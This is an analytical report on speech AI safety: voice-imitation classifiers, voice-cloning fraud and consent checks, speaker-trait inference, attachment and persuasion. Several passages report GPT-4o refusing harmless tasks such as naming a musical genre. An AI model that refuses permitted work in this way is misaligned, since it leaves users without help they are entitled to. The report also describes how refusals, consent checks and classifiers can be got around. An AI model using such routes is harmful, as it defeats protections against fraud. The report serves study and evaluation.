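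### What the figures mean when imitation is rare

Precision depends on how many deviations the test contains. Let π be the share of clips with a wrong voice, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of correct clips that the classifier rejects. Then

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

OpenAI doesn't publish π, the share of test clips that were deviations. If half of its English clips were deviations, then with a recall of 1.0 the formula becomes 0.96 = 1/(1 + *f*), and the false-alarm rate *f* is about 4.2 percent.

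Deviations should be far less common in real use than in the test. Suppose they occur once in 10,000 clips. The classifier catches that one and also raises a false alarm on about 417 of the other 9,999, so only one alarm in 418, or 0.24 percent, is genuine. The classifier's error rates are the same as in the test, but the share of genuine alarms is this low because correct speech vastly outnumbers the imitations.

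The assumption about the test makes a large difference:

| Share of deviations in the test | False-alarm rate implied by 0.96 precision | Genuine alarms if deviations occur once in 10,000 clips |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.2% | 0.24% |
| 10% | 0.46% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 0.042% | 19% |

Even in the most favourable of these cases, about four out of five alarms would be false. If deviations made up half the test, the false-alarm rate would be 4.2 percent, which is also hard to reconcile with a usable product. OpenAI describes its figures as performance "over a conversation" but does not explain how it combined the individual checks. If each test case was a whole conversation, one normal conversation in 24 would end by mistake. If each was a short clip, a normal conversation with 20 clips would have a 57 percent chance of ending by mistake, again assuming independent errors. Either deviations made up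 much less than half the test, or OpenAI chose ordinary clips that were harder to judge than everyday speech.

The difference between languages may also be larger than it looks. If both tests had the same share of deviations and perfect recall, a precision of 0.95 would mean about 26 percent more false alarms than 0.96. The published figures are rounded, so the actual difference could be smaller or larger, but more false alarms would fit OpenAI's remark about unnecessary disconnections.

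A sudden end to a conversation is weak evidence that the model has imitated anyone, because most of the people the classifier cuts off will have been listening to the correct voice. They lose their conversations so that other people don't hear an imitation, and this happens more often to speakers of some languages.

Whether that is reasonable depends on how the harm of a missed imitation compares with the harm of a false alarm. Suppose 100 clips in a million contain an imitation. At the 4.2 percent rate, a strict classifier catches all 100 and raises about 41,700 false alarms. For illustration, suppose a more tolerant threshold catches 90 and raises only 1,000 false alarms. The strict classifier would then cause about 4,070 more interruptions for each additional imitation it caught. That seems too many if the imitation is a brief accident that only the user hears. If someone was deliberately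 trying to make the model speak as another person, a developer might well accept them, especially since imitation would then be much more common than one clip in 10,000.

A developer can vary the response to an alarm. The software could discard a suspect half-sentence and generate it again in the preset voice, then end the conversation only if the mismatch continued. A false alarm would then cause a short pause. For GPT-4o, OpenAI mentions only blocking the output and ending the conversation.

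### GPT-Live without the safeguard

By 2026, OpenAI reported better behaviour from the model itself. Red teamers tested GPT-Live with its system-level safeguards switched off, so no separate program could catch a wrong voice. OpenAI said that voice cloning and impersonation were among the areas where the model was "policy-compliant by default", and that it focused on other risks, such as sexual content and emotional reliance.

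This suggests that GPT-Live stayed within the rules without a classifier's help, at least in the situations the testers tried. That would be an improvement on GPT-4o, for which OpenAI relied on a classifier to keep the risk minimal.

OpenAI doesn't say what caused the improvement. It may have trained the model more thoroughly to ignore the user's voice when it speaks, in which case an unusual cough or a very long conversation might still cause a slip. The design may instead leave the model little ability to copy a voice, which would make it safer in conditions that nobody tested. The speech it receives could contain few details about the speaker, as in SALM-Duplex, where *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models* found the user much harder to identify than in Moshi. Or the part that produces the sound could be limited to the preset voices.

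The phrase "by default" is also ambiguous. OpenAI began its red teaming with a version that had received no safety training, and says early findings showed which areas already complied. The model may therefore have passed before any such training, but the company doesn't state this. It is unclear whether the result covers accidental voice cloning. Testers who ask for a celebrity's voice and are refused learn little about what the model does when, for example, a user coughs. Testers did try "audio-specific perturbations", which might include noise, but OpenAI doesn't connect these tests with the finding on voice cloning.

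OpenAI doesn't disclose the number of attempts to make GPT-Live copy a voice or how many succeeded. The system card gives no precision or recall for a voice classifier. It also doesn't state whether the classifier from GPT-4o is still in use, or whether the live checks for potentially unsafe content also cover a wrong voice. In its launch announcement, OpenAI promises "safeguards to prevent it from imitating a real person's voice" but doesn't describe them. Since 31 July 2026, the company has also added a SynthID watermark to supported GPT-Live audio. The watermark can help someone establish later that a recording came from OpenAI's system, but it doesn't stop the model from using the wrong voice.

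Outside researchers could fill part of this gap by repeating Kyutai's test of Moshi on the developer version of GPT-Live-1. They would be testing the model together with whatever safeguards OpenAI runs around it. If a conversation disconnected suddenly, they would need to check whether the classifier had stopped an imitation in time or raised a false alarm.

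## Deliberate voice cloning and fraud

When GPT-4o unexpectedly began speaking in a red teamer's voice, the listener had good reason to know that something had gone wrong. In voice cloning, a fraudster uses the same ability to continue a voice from a short sample, but chooses whose voice it is, what it says and who hears it. OpenAI's classifier can cut off a conversation inside ChatGPT, but it can't help someone who answers the phone and hears a voice cloned with other software.

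### How the scam works

Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026) recounts how a man called Deborah Del Mastro in California and told her that a Mexican drug cartel was holding her 37-year-old daughter, Sarah. He then played a short recording of Sarah's voice, which sounded panicked, and Del Mastro wired him $5,400. When Sarah didn't appear at the agreed place, Del Mastro rang her and discovered the fraud, because Sarah answered from work.

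To clone a voice, a scammer first needs a sample of it. A few seconds are enough, according to Nautilus, and a scammer can collect them by making a short spam call and letting the person speak. OpenAI asks for at least five seconds of actual speech to create a custom voice for its newest speech model, and recommends a recording of 10 to 60 seconds. Many people have posted longer clips of themselves online.

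Cloning software then turns a sentence of the caller's choice, which can be very short, into speech in that voice. In Del Mastro's case, the man did the talking and the daughter's voice was only a recording, so he didn't need a model that could hold a conversation, and Del Mastro couldn't ask the voice a question.

The caller uses the rest of the call to create urgency and keep the victim from phoning the daughter, which would expose the fraud. Fear also makes a poor clone harder to notice, because few people know how a relative sounds when terrified, and a parent may put an odd tone down to panic or a bad line. A single sentence gives both human listeners and speaker-verification software very little to judge.

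Nautilus presents the case as voice cloning but doesn't explain how anyone established that the recording was synthetic. Another woman crying on the phone might have had the same effect. The official statistics have the same problem across many more cases.

### What the official figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online fraud. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints connected to AI, with losses of $893 million. According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, 2025 was the first year IC3 tracked AI separately. AI-related complaints accounted for about 2 percent of the year's complaints and 4 percent of the $20.9 billion in total losses.

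The FBI counts cloned voices in the same AI category as chatbot scripts, fake profiles and generated videos. The table shows four types of fraud in which the FBI says criminals use false voices.

| Type of fraud | AI-related complaints | Losses | Possible role of a false voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | Celebrities or executives seem to promote a scheme |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | A cloned voice requests a wire payment |
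| Confidence and romance | 626 | $19.0 million | A relative seems to call in distress |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million | A job applicant disguises their voice in an online interview |
| All AI-related complaints | 22,364 | $893.3 million | |

The closest available figure for cloned voices is the FBI's estimate for "distress" scams, in which someone imitates a loved one in trouble. Victims claimed losses of more than $5 million, about 0.6 percent of the AI-related total. The FBI describes voice cloning as part of these scams but doesn't explain how it knows when a caller used it. It's also unclear whether the $5 million is part of the $19 million for confidence and romance fraud.

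Investment fraud makes up 71 percent of the $893 million in AI-related losses, so the total is a poor measure of calls like the one to Del Mastro. AARP, the American organisation for older people, lists "family in distress" calls first when it explains the total, which could easily lead readers to think they account for a large part of it. AARP also cites a Federal Trade Commission figure of $7.9 billion lost to investment scams in 2025, which includes scams with and without AI.

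The true amount could still be much higher. PPC Land points out that IC3 applied the AI label only when the person filing the complaint mentioned AI, and a victim who never suspects a clone won't mention one. Investment fraud losses exceeded $8 billion in total, of which $632 million was labelled AI-related, and the FBI takes this gap as evidence that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. But the gap would look the same if most investment fraud didn't use AI. Some people who have read about cloned voices may also wrongly blame AI for a call in which the crying voice belonged to a human accomplice.

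People aged 60 and over filed 14 percent of the AI-related complaints and reported 39 percent of the losses. Their average loss was about $112,000, compared with about $40,000 for all AI-related complaints. The business cases are rarer but cost more, about $224,000 each, which helps explain why a fraudster might take the trouble to clone one executive's voice. Because the category is new, the figures can't confirm Nautilus' statement that voice-cloning scams are becoming more common.

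### How convincing the voices are

A listener can detect a clone by noticing that the voice isn't human or that it doesn't belong to the supposed speaker. Noticing that a voice isn't human is becoming less reliable. CzechCrunch's *Směje se uprostřed věty a mluví jako člověk* describes two experiences of Mehab Qureshi, a writer at TheStreet. When Qureshi used a voice agent to book a table, the restaurant's owner knew immediately that an AI was calling. But while listening to recordings of a newer model, Dessa, Qureshi forgot for a moment that it was a machine.

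In October 2026, Block, the payments company run by Jack Dorsey, presented Dessa, a full-duplex speech-to-speech model. Block says it trained Dessa on recordings of human conversation, without text or a previously trained model. Dessa laughs in the middle of sentences, gasps at good news and asks a speaker who sounds far away to come closer to the microphone. Infobae's *La empresa de Jack Dorsey creó una inteligencia artificial de voz entrenada* (2026) reports that Dessa mistakenly calls the other speaker "Ronaldo" in one recording, and that Block has not explained the mistake. When the speaker corrects it, Dessa laughs and stumbles slightly, according to Financial Express' *Why Jack Dorsey’s new voice AI is taking over social feeds*. The error probably makes the voice more convincing, since people also get names wrong and laugh about it.

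These impressions are weak evidence of what Dessa could do on the phone. The News International's *Block’s Dessa AI voice model learned to talk without text* cautions that every demonstration so far comes from Block, which could choose its best recordings. Critics also knew what they were listening to, unlike a scam victim.

A fair test would play real and cloned recordings over a phone line to listeners who know the speakers, and count both the clones they accept and the real voices they reject. The proportion of clones would matter, as it did for OpenAI's classifier. If half the recordings are fake, listeners have reason to doubt every one. At home, almost every call in a daughter's voice is from her, so a parent who does well in the test may still accept a clone there.

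People can also trust a voice that doesn't belong to anyone they know. In a study in the *Journal of Marketing Research*, Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher at the University of Cincinnati, and her colleagues found that people are more easily persuaded by voices similar to their own. Hyun explained the study in an interview with Nautilus. The researchers first calculated how closely the voices of entrepreneurs on the television programme *Shark Tank* resembled those of the investors they were asking for money. They had no recordings of potential backers on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, so there they measured how close each entrepreneur's voice was to the average human voice, on the theory that an average voice sounds familiar to more people.

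The effect of timbre, the characteristic quality of a voice, remained after the researchers controlled for gender and pitch. Hyun says similarity matters most when listeners have no other way to judge what they hear, and a call from a stranger fits that description. She gives no effect sizes in the interview. The television and crowdfunding results could partly reflect something else that similar-sounding people share, such as a regional background. The team's experiments with AI voices are more useful here because an experimenter can change the voice without changing the message.

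None of the AI voices sounded exactly like the participant, so the results don't show whether a perfect copy would be persuasive. Hyun suspects that a perfect copy might seem creepy, much as people cringe at recordings of themselves. If she is right, a salesman or fraudster would find the imitation that OpenAI tried to prevent in GPT-4o less useful than a voice that only resembled the listener's. A voice assistant already receives the sample of the user's speech needed to design such a voice.

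### From limited access to products on sale

OpenAI announced a voice-cloning model called Voice Engine in 2024 but limited access to it. The company released GPT-4o the same year with preset voices only. Other companies were already selling voice cloning to the public, and the large AI developers followed in 2026.

In January, The Decoder's *Google appears to be preparing voice cloning for Gemini 3 Flash* reported that a hidden option called "Create Your Voice" had been found in Google's developer tools. It opened a window for recording or uploading speech but didn't work yet. Google's documentation now includes the function. Its page *Voice replication* explains that developers can use a replicated voice in the Gemini API, the service through which outside programs reach Google's models, with either a persistent voice ID or a "stateless" key. Google presumably stores the voice when a developer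 uses an ID, but customers who use a key seem to keep the necessary data themselves, which could make it harder for Google to withdraw a voice later. Google's Japanese guide *テキスト読み上げ生成(TTS)* lists replicated voices among the options for the speech model Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS.

xAI also introduced custom voices in 2026. Social Media Today reports that creating one requires only a few seconds of audio, and mentions customer support, narration in the user's own voice and accessibility as possible uses. If a company refuses to sell voice clones, it loses customers who want them for ordinary reasons like these to its competitors.

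OpenAI has been more cautious. When it opened GPT-Live-1 to developers in September 2026, it told those who wanted custom voices to ask its sales team whether they were eligible. Its documentation limits each approved organisation to 20 voices made from recordings. This cap would greatly hinder family scams, which need a different voice for almost every victim, but it would do much less to stop someone using one celebrity's voice to deceive thousands of people.

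All API customers can create a voice for GPT-Live from a written description, without a recording or anyone's consent. OpenAI suggests describing nine qualities, including accent, apparent age, pitch and texture, and forbids requests to imitate a named person. Nine broad qualities are unlikely to reproduce a daughter's voice well enough to fool her mother, but they might be enough for the looser resemblance that Hyun's team studied. OpenAI's ban on impersonation doesn't clearly cover a voice that shares a customer's accent, age and pitch, and a consent check wouldn't apply because the voice belongs to no particular person.

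### What a consent check can establish

Companies that clone from recordings usually ask for some evidence that the speaker agrees. Social Media Today quotes xAI's description of its check, which works as follows:

1. The customer supplies a recording of the voice to be cloned.

2. The speaker reads a verification phrase aloud.

3. Speech-recognition software transcribes the reading as it happens and compares the words with the phrase.

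4. The system calculates speaker embeddings, the numerical descriptions of a voice, for the reading and for the full recording.

5. If the two embeddings are similar enough, the system treats both clips as the same person and allows the clone.

The system needs both comparisons. If it checked only the words, someone could read the phrase and then supply another person's recording. A check of the voices alone would accept two clips from the same public speech, even if the speaker had had no contact with xAI.

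The phrase confirms that the right words reached the system in a voice similar to the one in the recording. xAI says this confirms "intent and presence", but a clone from a less careful product could in principle speak the words too. A separate detector for synthetic speech would help, but xAI doesn't mention one in its description.

Like other speaker checks, the embedding comparison can confuse siblings, so it might accept a brother's reading as consent from the person in the recording. An impostor could also look for someone with a similar voice. A stricter threshold would turn away more genuine customers, especially those who read the phrase flatly but supplied a lively recording.

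A correct match shows that two voice samples come from the same person, but not who that person is, or whether they understood the phrase or read it under pressure. People can also change their minds later, and Social Media Today asks what happens to an employee's cloned voice after the employee leaves the company. A one-time check doesn't cover these cases, so the provider also needs a way to withdraw a voice. OpenAI appears to have one, since its instructions for developers explain the error that a revoked voice produces.

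OpenAI's check uses a fixed consent sentence for each of 16 languages. The English one begins "I am the owner of this voice" and gives OpenAI permission to make a synthetic model of it. The system rejects any deviation from the script, as well as a sample from a different speaker. The explicit wording should make clear to the person reading it what they are agreeing to. But because the sentence is fixed, someone could prepare a recording of it in advance or reuse an old one.

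Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* takes the opposite approach. A language model writes two new sentences for each session. One states the speaker's consent and names the cloning model, and the other is about an everyday subject such as weather or food, so that the recording contains a wider range of speech sounds. An old recording can't be reused because it won't match the new text, but a live voice clone can read new sentences as easily as old ones.

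### How much the checks differ

In March 2025, the American non-profit Consumer Reports compared six voice cloning products, from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Its investigators tried to clone a colleague's voice from existing audio. Its report, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, concludes that four of the companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

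Those four were ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) explains that they asked the investigators only to tick a box, or make a similar declaration, to confirm that they had the right to clone the voice. Such a declaration may help a company in a later dispute, but it contains no evidence from the person whose voice is being cloned. Descript required a recorded consent statement, which Consumer Reports considered easy to bypass. Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* therefore includes Descript with the other four when it reports that five products had safeguards that users could easily bypass.

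The investigators used one employee's voice and examined what each company required, not how good the clones were. Their findings are well over a year old, and at least one of the products has changed. According to its guide *Migrating voice cloning consent*, Speechify now requires developers who use its service to submit a recording of a time-limited phrase that the company issues. Speechify transcribes the recording, compares it with the phrase and keeps it as a record of consent. This is a clear improvement on a ticked box. The guide is undated, so it doesn't show whether Speechify made the change before or after it came under legal pressure.

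That pressure came in July 2026, when the Consumer Federation of America (2026), a consumer group, accused Speechify of making convincing impersonation remarkably easy, with virtually no meaningful safeguards against fraud. The group based its complaint on the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices, similar state laws and state laws on digital forgery. It asked regulators to investigate the company for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. If regulators accept the argument, a company that releases a cloning tool without an adequate check could be liable, as well as the customer who misuses it. A Berlin court ruled in August 2025 that unauthorised AI cloning of a voice violates personality rights, according to PPC Land. That ruling gives people a claim after their voice has been cloned, but it doesn't specify which check a developer should build before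 release.

### Whether limits on one product help

A fraudster whom OpenAI turns away can try another company. Social Media Today argues similarly that AI tools will produce more deepfakes anyway and that xAI's voice-cloning product adds no major new risk. The publication suggests that xAI could even claim to improve safety, because its check requires a real person to supply and approve the recording, but it still expects misuse.

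The argument is persuasive for a scam like the one against Del Mastro. The caller needed a few seconds of recorded speech, and in 2025 several products would have produced them for a user who ticked a box, so OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-Live-1 would have made no difference. But every company that sells cloning could use the same excuse, and together these companies determine how easy it is to find a tool. The argument therefore supports strengthening the weakest checks more than it supports dropping the stronger ones.

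It also assumes that the products do the same thing. A conversational model with a cloned voice could answer the mother's questions, which a recording can't do, and could make many such calls at once. OpenAI built GPT-Live-1 to work over the telephone and charges $0.05 per minute for the voice part of the service. A thousand three-minute calls, which would take one person 50 hours, would cost $150 plus charges for the phone line and the model in the background. The price shows how little the technology costs to run, although OpenAI screens its custom-voice customers, so a fraudster may not be able to buy these calls from the company.

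Fraudsters could already build a cascade from a language model and cloned text-to-speech, but the delays of several seconds in older systems would give many of them away. Speech-to-speech models have largely removed that clue. A longer conversation, however, gives the victim more speech to judge and a chance to ask something only the real relative would know. To answer, the caller would need information about the family as well as a good clone. That information is hard to collect for thousands of people, so large-scale calls may be better suited to scams that imitate an executive or a celebrity.

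Limits on a hosted model work because the developer runs it. OpenAI can check who its customers are, stop a conversation or revoke a voice. Block says that Dessa runs on a MacBook Pro with an M4 Max chip or better, without an outside server. If Block released the model for people to run on their own computers, it would lose those controls, and anyone with a copy could remove any classifier included with it. Checking what Dessa says would also require separate speech-recognition software, because the model produces no text.

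Some people reacted to the recordings by predicting "a new era of scam calls", according to The News International's *Jack Dorsey’s Block launches Dessa AI voice model, but users aren’t happy*. Block has not released Dessa to the public, but it plans to give a small group of AI safety researchers early access to look for risks that its own team hasn't anticipated. The team already knows the risk of voice cloning well, because it includes former members of a Toronto company, also called Dessa, that became known in 2019 for recreating the voice of the podcaster Joe Rogan, according to Infobae. Block presents the new model as a conversation partner, not a cloning tool. But the model learned entirely from recordings in which people go on speaking in their own voices, so the researchers could usefully start by checking whether it ever continues a conversation in the researchers' voices.

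## Other behaviours that arrive with speech

The acoustic detail that lets a model copy a voice could also help it recognise the speaker or guess what sort of person is talking. OpenAI therefore had to decide which questions about a voice GPT-4o should answer.

### Questions about the speaker

Speaker identification means naming a person from the sound of their voice. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests to do this because the ability could expose private individuals, or public figures in obscure recordings, and could help with surveillance. The model may still use what the speaker says. It can name a speaker who introduces herself. If a stranger recites "four score and seven years ago", it should attribute the quotation to Abraham Lincoln, but it should refuse to name a celebrity who says an ordinary sentence.

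OpenAI uses the term "ungrounded inference" for guesses that the sound alone can't support, such as guesses about a speaker's intelligence, religion, politics or criminal record. GPT-4o should refuse to make these guesses too. An answer would have to rely on a stereotype, and someone could lose an opportunity because of it.

OpenAI classes accent and nationality as "sensitive trait attribution", because a listener could plausibly work them out from the audio. GPT-4o should answer questions about them cautiously, with wording such as "Based on the audio, they sound like they have a British accent." OpenAI also sees risks in these answers, including surveillance and worse service for people with certain voices. It doesn't explain why it chose a cautious answer over a refusal, but the recording does contain evidence for the answer, and an assistant that couldn't discuss accents would be of little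 use to an actor or a language learner.

The company tested an early version of the model and the released one:

| Test | Early GPT-4o | Released GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to identify a speaker when it should | 83% | 98% |
| Answers when it should, as with a famous quotation | 70% | 83% |
| Responds correctly to questions about traits | 60% | 84% |

GPT-4o improved on both tests, so it learned to tell the two kinds of request apart. A model that simply refused everything would have improved only on the first. GPT-4o still turned down about one in six questions that it should have answered. The trait score is harder to interpret because it combines refusing to guess someone's intelligence with giving a hedged answer about their accent. OpenAI doesn't give separate scores, so the 16 percent of responses that were wrong could be offensive guesses, needless refusals or a mixture.

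### What models can guess from a voice

OpenAI's rules are based on the assumption that some traits can't be heard. *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much 13 audio models could guess about a speaker. It used 22,064 real recordings, mostly from public lectures, and took the correct answers from speakers' biographies and other records. Each model received a clip and a question about one of eight traits, with no other context. Another language model judged whether the answer was right.

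The table gives the percentage of questions each model refused, followed by the percentage it answered correctly. The last column averages the results for nine models that Wang and colleagues class as open-source.

| Trait | GPT-4o-Audio | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Open-source average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 63 / 4 | 1 / 94 | 1 / 93 |
| Age | 26 / 3 | 0 / 39 | 1 / 31 |
| Accent | 54 / 6 | 1 / 54 | 0 / 26 |
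| Weight | 100 / 0 | 1 / 39 | 11 / 25 |
| Health | 20 / 35 | 1 / 45 | 10 / 43 |
| Education | 65 / 21 | 29 / 9 | 5 / 15 |
| Income | 94 / 0 | 46 / 35 | 20 / 26 |
| Social stratum | 49 / 15 | 5 / 47 | 5 / 27 |

The gender result is unsurprising, since people can usually guess gender from a voice. The income result is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's distinction, because the company lists socioeconomic status among the traits that sound alone can't reveal. Qwen3-Omni-Flash, the best model on the income question, was right 61 percent of the time.

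That doesn't necessarily mean the model can infer income from a voice. It scored only 8 percent on social stratum, a closely related trait, so it may have done well on income because its habitual guesses happened to match the available answers. To check whether the words in the clips gave the answers away, Wang and colleagues supplied only transcripts, and accuracy fell below chance. They conclude that the voice provided the information. But a model that guesses should score close to chance. A lower score suggests that many replies to the transcripts contained no usable guess, so the words may have helped more than the comparison implies.

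GPT-4o-Audio refused far more often than most of the other models, but its education scores suggest that its training hid an ability without removing it. It answered 35 percent of the education questions and got about 59 percent of those right, or 21 percent of the total. Qwen3-Omni-Flash, which refused almost none, was right 58 percent of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because GPT-4o-Audio may have refused the harder clips. Still, someone who found a way around the refusals might get useful guesses.

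It also refused more than half of the accent questions, which according to OpenAI's own rules it should have answered with a hedge.

### Refusals that seem excessive

An earlier independent study found the same excessive caution in many other tasks. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode*, tested the version that OpenAI offered to developers in October 2024. Their main test set, Dynamic-SUPERB, contains 180 tasks in speech, music and other sound. They counted refusals by searching for words such as "sorry" and by asking a second language model to classify the replies. They also checked replies by hand because the second model sometimes mistook a correct answer for a refusal.

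GPT-4o refused almost every request to classify a speaker by age or gender, as OpenAI intended. It was less consistent when asked whether two clips came from the same person. The test set contains two versions of this task, with different instructions and recordings, and GPT-4o tended to refuse one and answer the other. This safeguard therefore gives little protection against someone willing to rephrase the request.

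Many of the refused tasks seem harmless. GPT-4o often wouldn't count the speakers in a recording, name a musical genre or say whether a tune was in a major or minor key. It refused about 90 percent of questions that asked it to choose a speaker's distance from the microphone. When it could answer freely, it usually gave a range, such as 1.5 to 2 metres. Lin and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's training against misinformation taught the model to decline tasks that were too hard. The distance results fit this explanation, because a range is easier to get right than a single value.

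The caution may also have had a benefit. On another test, of whether models claim to hear sounds that aren't there, GPT-4o correctly answered no 84 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for the next best model. It refused only about 1 percent of those questions and a similar share in a 10,000-question test of audio reasoning, so its excessive refusals were concentrated in particular tasks.

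GPT-4o refused nearly all requests to say whether a singing voice, an instrument or background noise was artificial, and scored between 0 and 1.6 percent. Refusals counted as wrong answers, so the scores don't measure how well it could tell the difference. On machine-generated speech, it did worse than most of the other models. This version would have been a poor choice for someone trying to check whether a caller had cloned a relative's voice.

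A blanket ban on recognising voices would also cause a problem for shared assistants, which may need to know who is speaking to avoid telling one person what another said in confidence. *VoxPrivacy* (2026) presents a test for this kind of privacy and notes that a speech model has to infer from the voice who is talking. The model could do this without knowing anyone's name, by checking whether the person asking sounds like the person who told it the secret. But GPT-4o answered when asked to make this same comparison in one version of the task and refused in the other.

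### Songs, foreign accents and erotic speech

Some unwanted behaviour concerns how the model uses its own voice. OpenAI had presented singing as something the old cascade couldn't do, but then restricted it, partly because a model trained on recordings may reproduce copyrighted ones. Moshi exactly completed a clip that recurred in its training data, which shows that a speech model can reproduce recordings it was trained on.

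To stop GPT-4o from reproducing copyrighted music, OpenAI trained it to refuse requests for protected material and adapted some of its text filters to spoken conversations. A text filter can recognise famous lyrics, but a hummed melody leaves nothing useful in a transcript, so OpenAI also built filters that detect and block music in the output. During the limited early release of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, it also instructed the model not to sing at all. Such an instruction is quick to add but, unlike a filter, works only if the model follows it. OpenAI has published no error rates for the music filters.

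Lin and colleagues found that GPT-4o also refused every request to turn a musical score into singing, a task that has little to do with copying a hit song. They attribute the refusals to the rules on copyright and preset voices, although the model may simply have been unable to do the task.

Red teamers sometimes heard a non-native accent when GPT-4o spoke languages other than English, which raised concerns that the model favoured certain languages and ways of speaking. OpenAI lists this among the problems for which safeguards were new or still in development, and names no specific remedy. The voice classifier is unlikely to help, because the voice is correct and only the pronunciation is wrong.

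OpenAI doesn't explain the accent. One possible cause is the voice sample in the system message. If the actor recorded it in English, a model trained to continue that voice might carry English speech habits into French or Korean. The training that keeps GPT-4o from sounding like the user could then also give it a foreign accent. A shortage of good recordings in some languages would have a similar effect. The diverse user voices in GPT-4o's training mainly help it respond equally well to people with different accents, rather than speak with those accents itself.

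OpenAI set a stricter rule for erotic and violent speech than for text, because hearing such material may affect people more than reading it. An existing moderation classifier checks a transcript of the user's request and blocks the reply if the user asked for erotic or violent content.

This reuses a tested tool, but like OpenAI's other transcript checks, it can't detect how the words are spoken. If a user asked the model to read a weather forecast in a breathy voice, the transcript would show an ordinary forecast. OpenAI doesn't mention a classifier that checks the audio for erotic delivery, and it gives no separate results for this safeguard.

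### Attachment to a voice

The safeguards so far address what the model says or how it sounds, but not the attachment some early testers seemed to form to it. OpenAI speculated that people who form relationships with a talking assistant might need less human company, which could help lonely users but weaken healthy relationships. It also wondered whether users, who can interrupt GPT-4o whenever they like, might start interrupting other people in the same way.

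*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI with 981 people. Participants had to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. At the end, they compared the groups' loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with harmful consequences.

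Both voice groups were slightly less lonely, less dependent and less prone to problematic use than the text group, after the researchers accounted for time spent with the chatbot and participants' initial scores. The largest difference was 0.11 on a scale from 1 to 5, for emotional dependence with the engaging voice.

Accounting for time may make the voices look less harmful than they are, though. People spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with the text version, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one. Those who spent longer also ended the study lonelier and more dependent, and saw less of other people. If long conversations cause some of this, a voice can do harm by keeping people talking, and a comparison of users who spent equal time leaves that harm out. The experiment can't show whether long conversations are a cause, because participants chose how long to talk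 and loneliness may have led some of them to talk longer.

The small advantages of voice also faded among the heaviest users. With long daily use, people in the neutral-voice group socialised less and showed more problematic use of the chatbot than those in the text group. Fang and colleagues had no group that went without a chatbot, so they can't say whether any version was better than no chatbot at all.

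Typed conversations were also more emotional than spoken ones, contrary to the idea that a humanlike voice naturally draws out more feeling. Participants disclosed more about themselves in text, perhaps because other people in the room can't overhear typing. Automated classifiers also found empathy in 47 percent of the model's text messages, compared with 43 percent for the engaging voice and 29 percent for the neutral one. The researchers created the two voices with written instructions that affected both tone and content, so the study can't isolate the effect of sound.

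The classifiers judged that the model ignored the user's boundaries, for example by failing to notice that someone was uncomfortable or needed space, in 14 percent of messages with the engaging voice and 3 percent in text. This difference looks like an unintended result of live speech. Fang and colleagues suggest that the voice system may have cut people off before they finished their thoughts. If so, the turn detectors that may have helped trigger voice imitation also made the assistant seem inconsiderate.

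The assistant's voice may matter too. Participants whose assistant had a voice of the opposite gender ended the study lonelier and more emotionally dependent. The researchers assigned the male-sounding and female-sounding voices at random, which makes this result more credible than most of their findings about personal characteristics. But it was one of many exploratory comparisons, some of which would probably look significant by chance.

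A few people could also have become strongly attached without changing the averages much. Dependence was low after the first week, at 1.45 out of 5, and four weeks is a short time for a relationship to develop. OpenAI now scores its newer voice model, GPT-Live, for emotional reliance before release.

### Persuasion by voice

In 2024, OpenAI also tested whether GPT-4o's voice could change political preferences. More than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race either listened to a recorded clip or had a conversation, with GPT-4o or a human as the speaker. GPT-4o's clips had 78 percent as much effect as human clips, and its conversations had 65 percent as much as human conversations. Little of either AI effect remained a week later, when it measured 0.8 percent for conversations and −0.72 percent for clips.

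OpenAI rated the persuasion risk of GPT-4o's voice as low, while its text narrowly reached medium. OpenAI had changed the method for the voice study, so the difference in ratings doesn't show that speech made the model less persuasive.

The voice result is now mainly of historical interest, since later models have out-persuaded much stronger human opponents in writing. In June 2026, a group from Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions published *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. The revised version has a more precise title, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), since all four experiments used typed conversations.

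Across 18,978 conversations, the AI models shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In the last experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and talking to a professional canvasser by about 7 pence.

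The AI's advantage most likely came from the length and speed of its replies, which matters for speech. Its average reply contained 294 words and appeared in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to produce 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

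A spoken conversation would impose part of that limit automatically. At 150 words per minute, a 294-word reply takes almost two minutes to say, and a listener can't skim it. The human would speed up, because saying 54 words takes only about 22 seconds. The gap should therefore shrink, though this is only a prediction. Even the slowed-down AI matched the coached debaters, so a current voice model might still persuade as well as an expert. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that humans may gain or lose persuasiveness when people can hear or see them.

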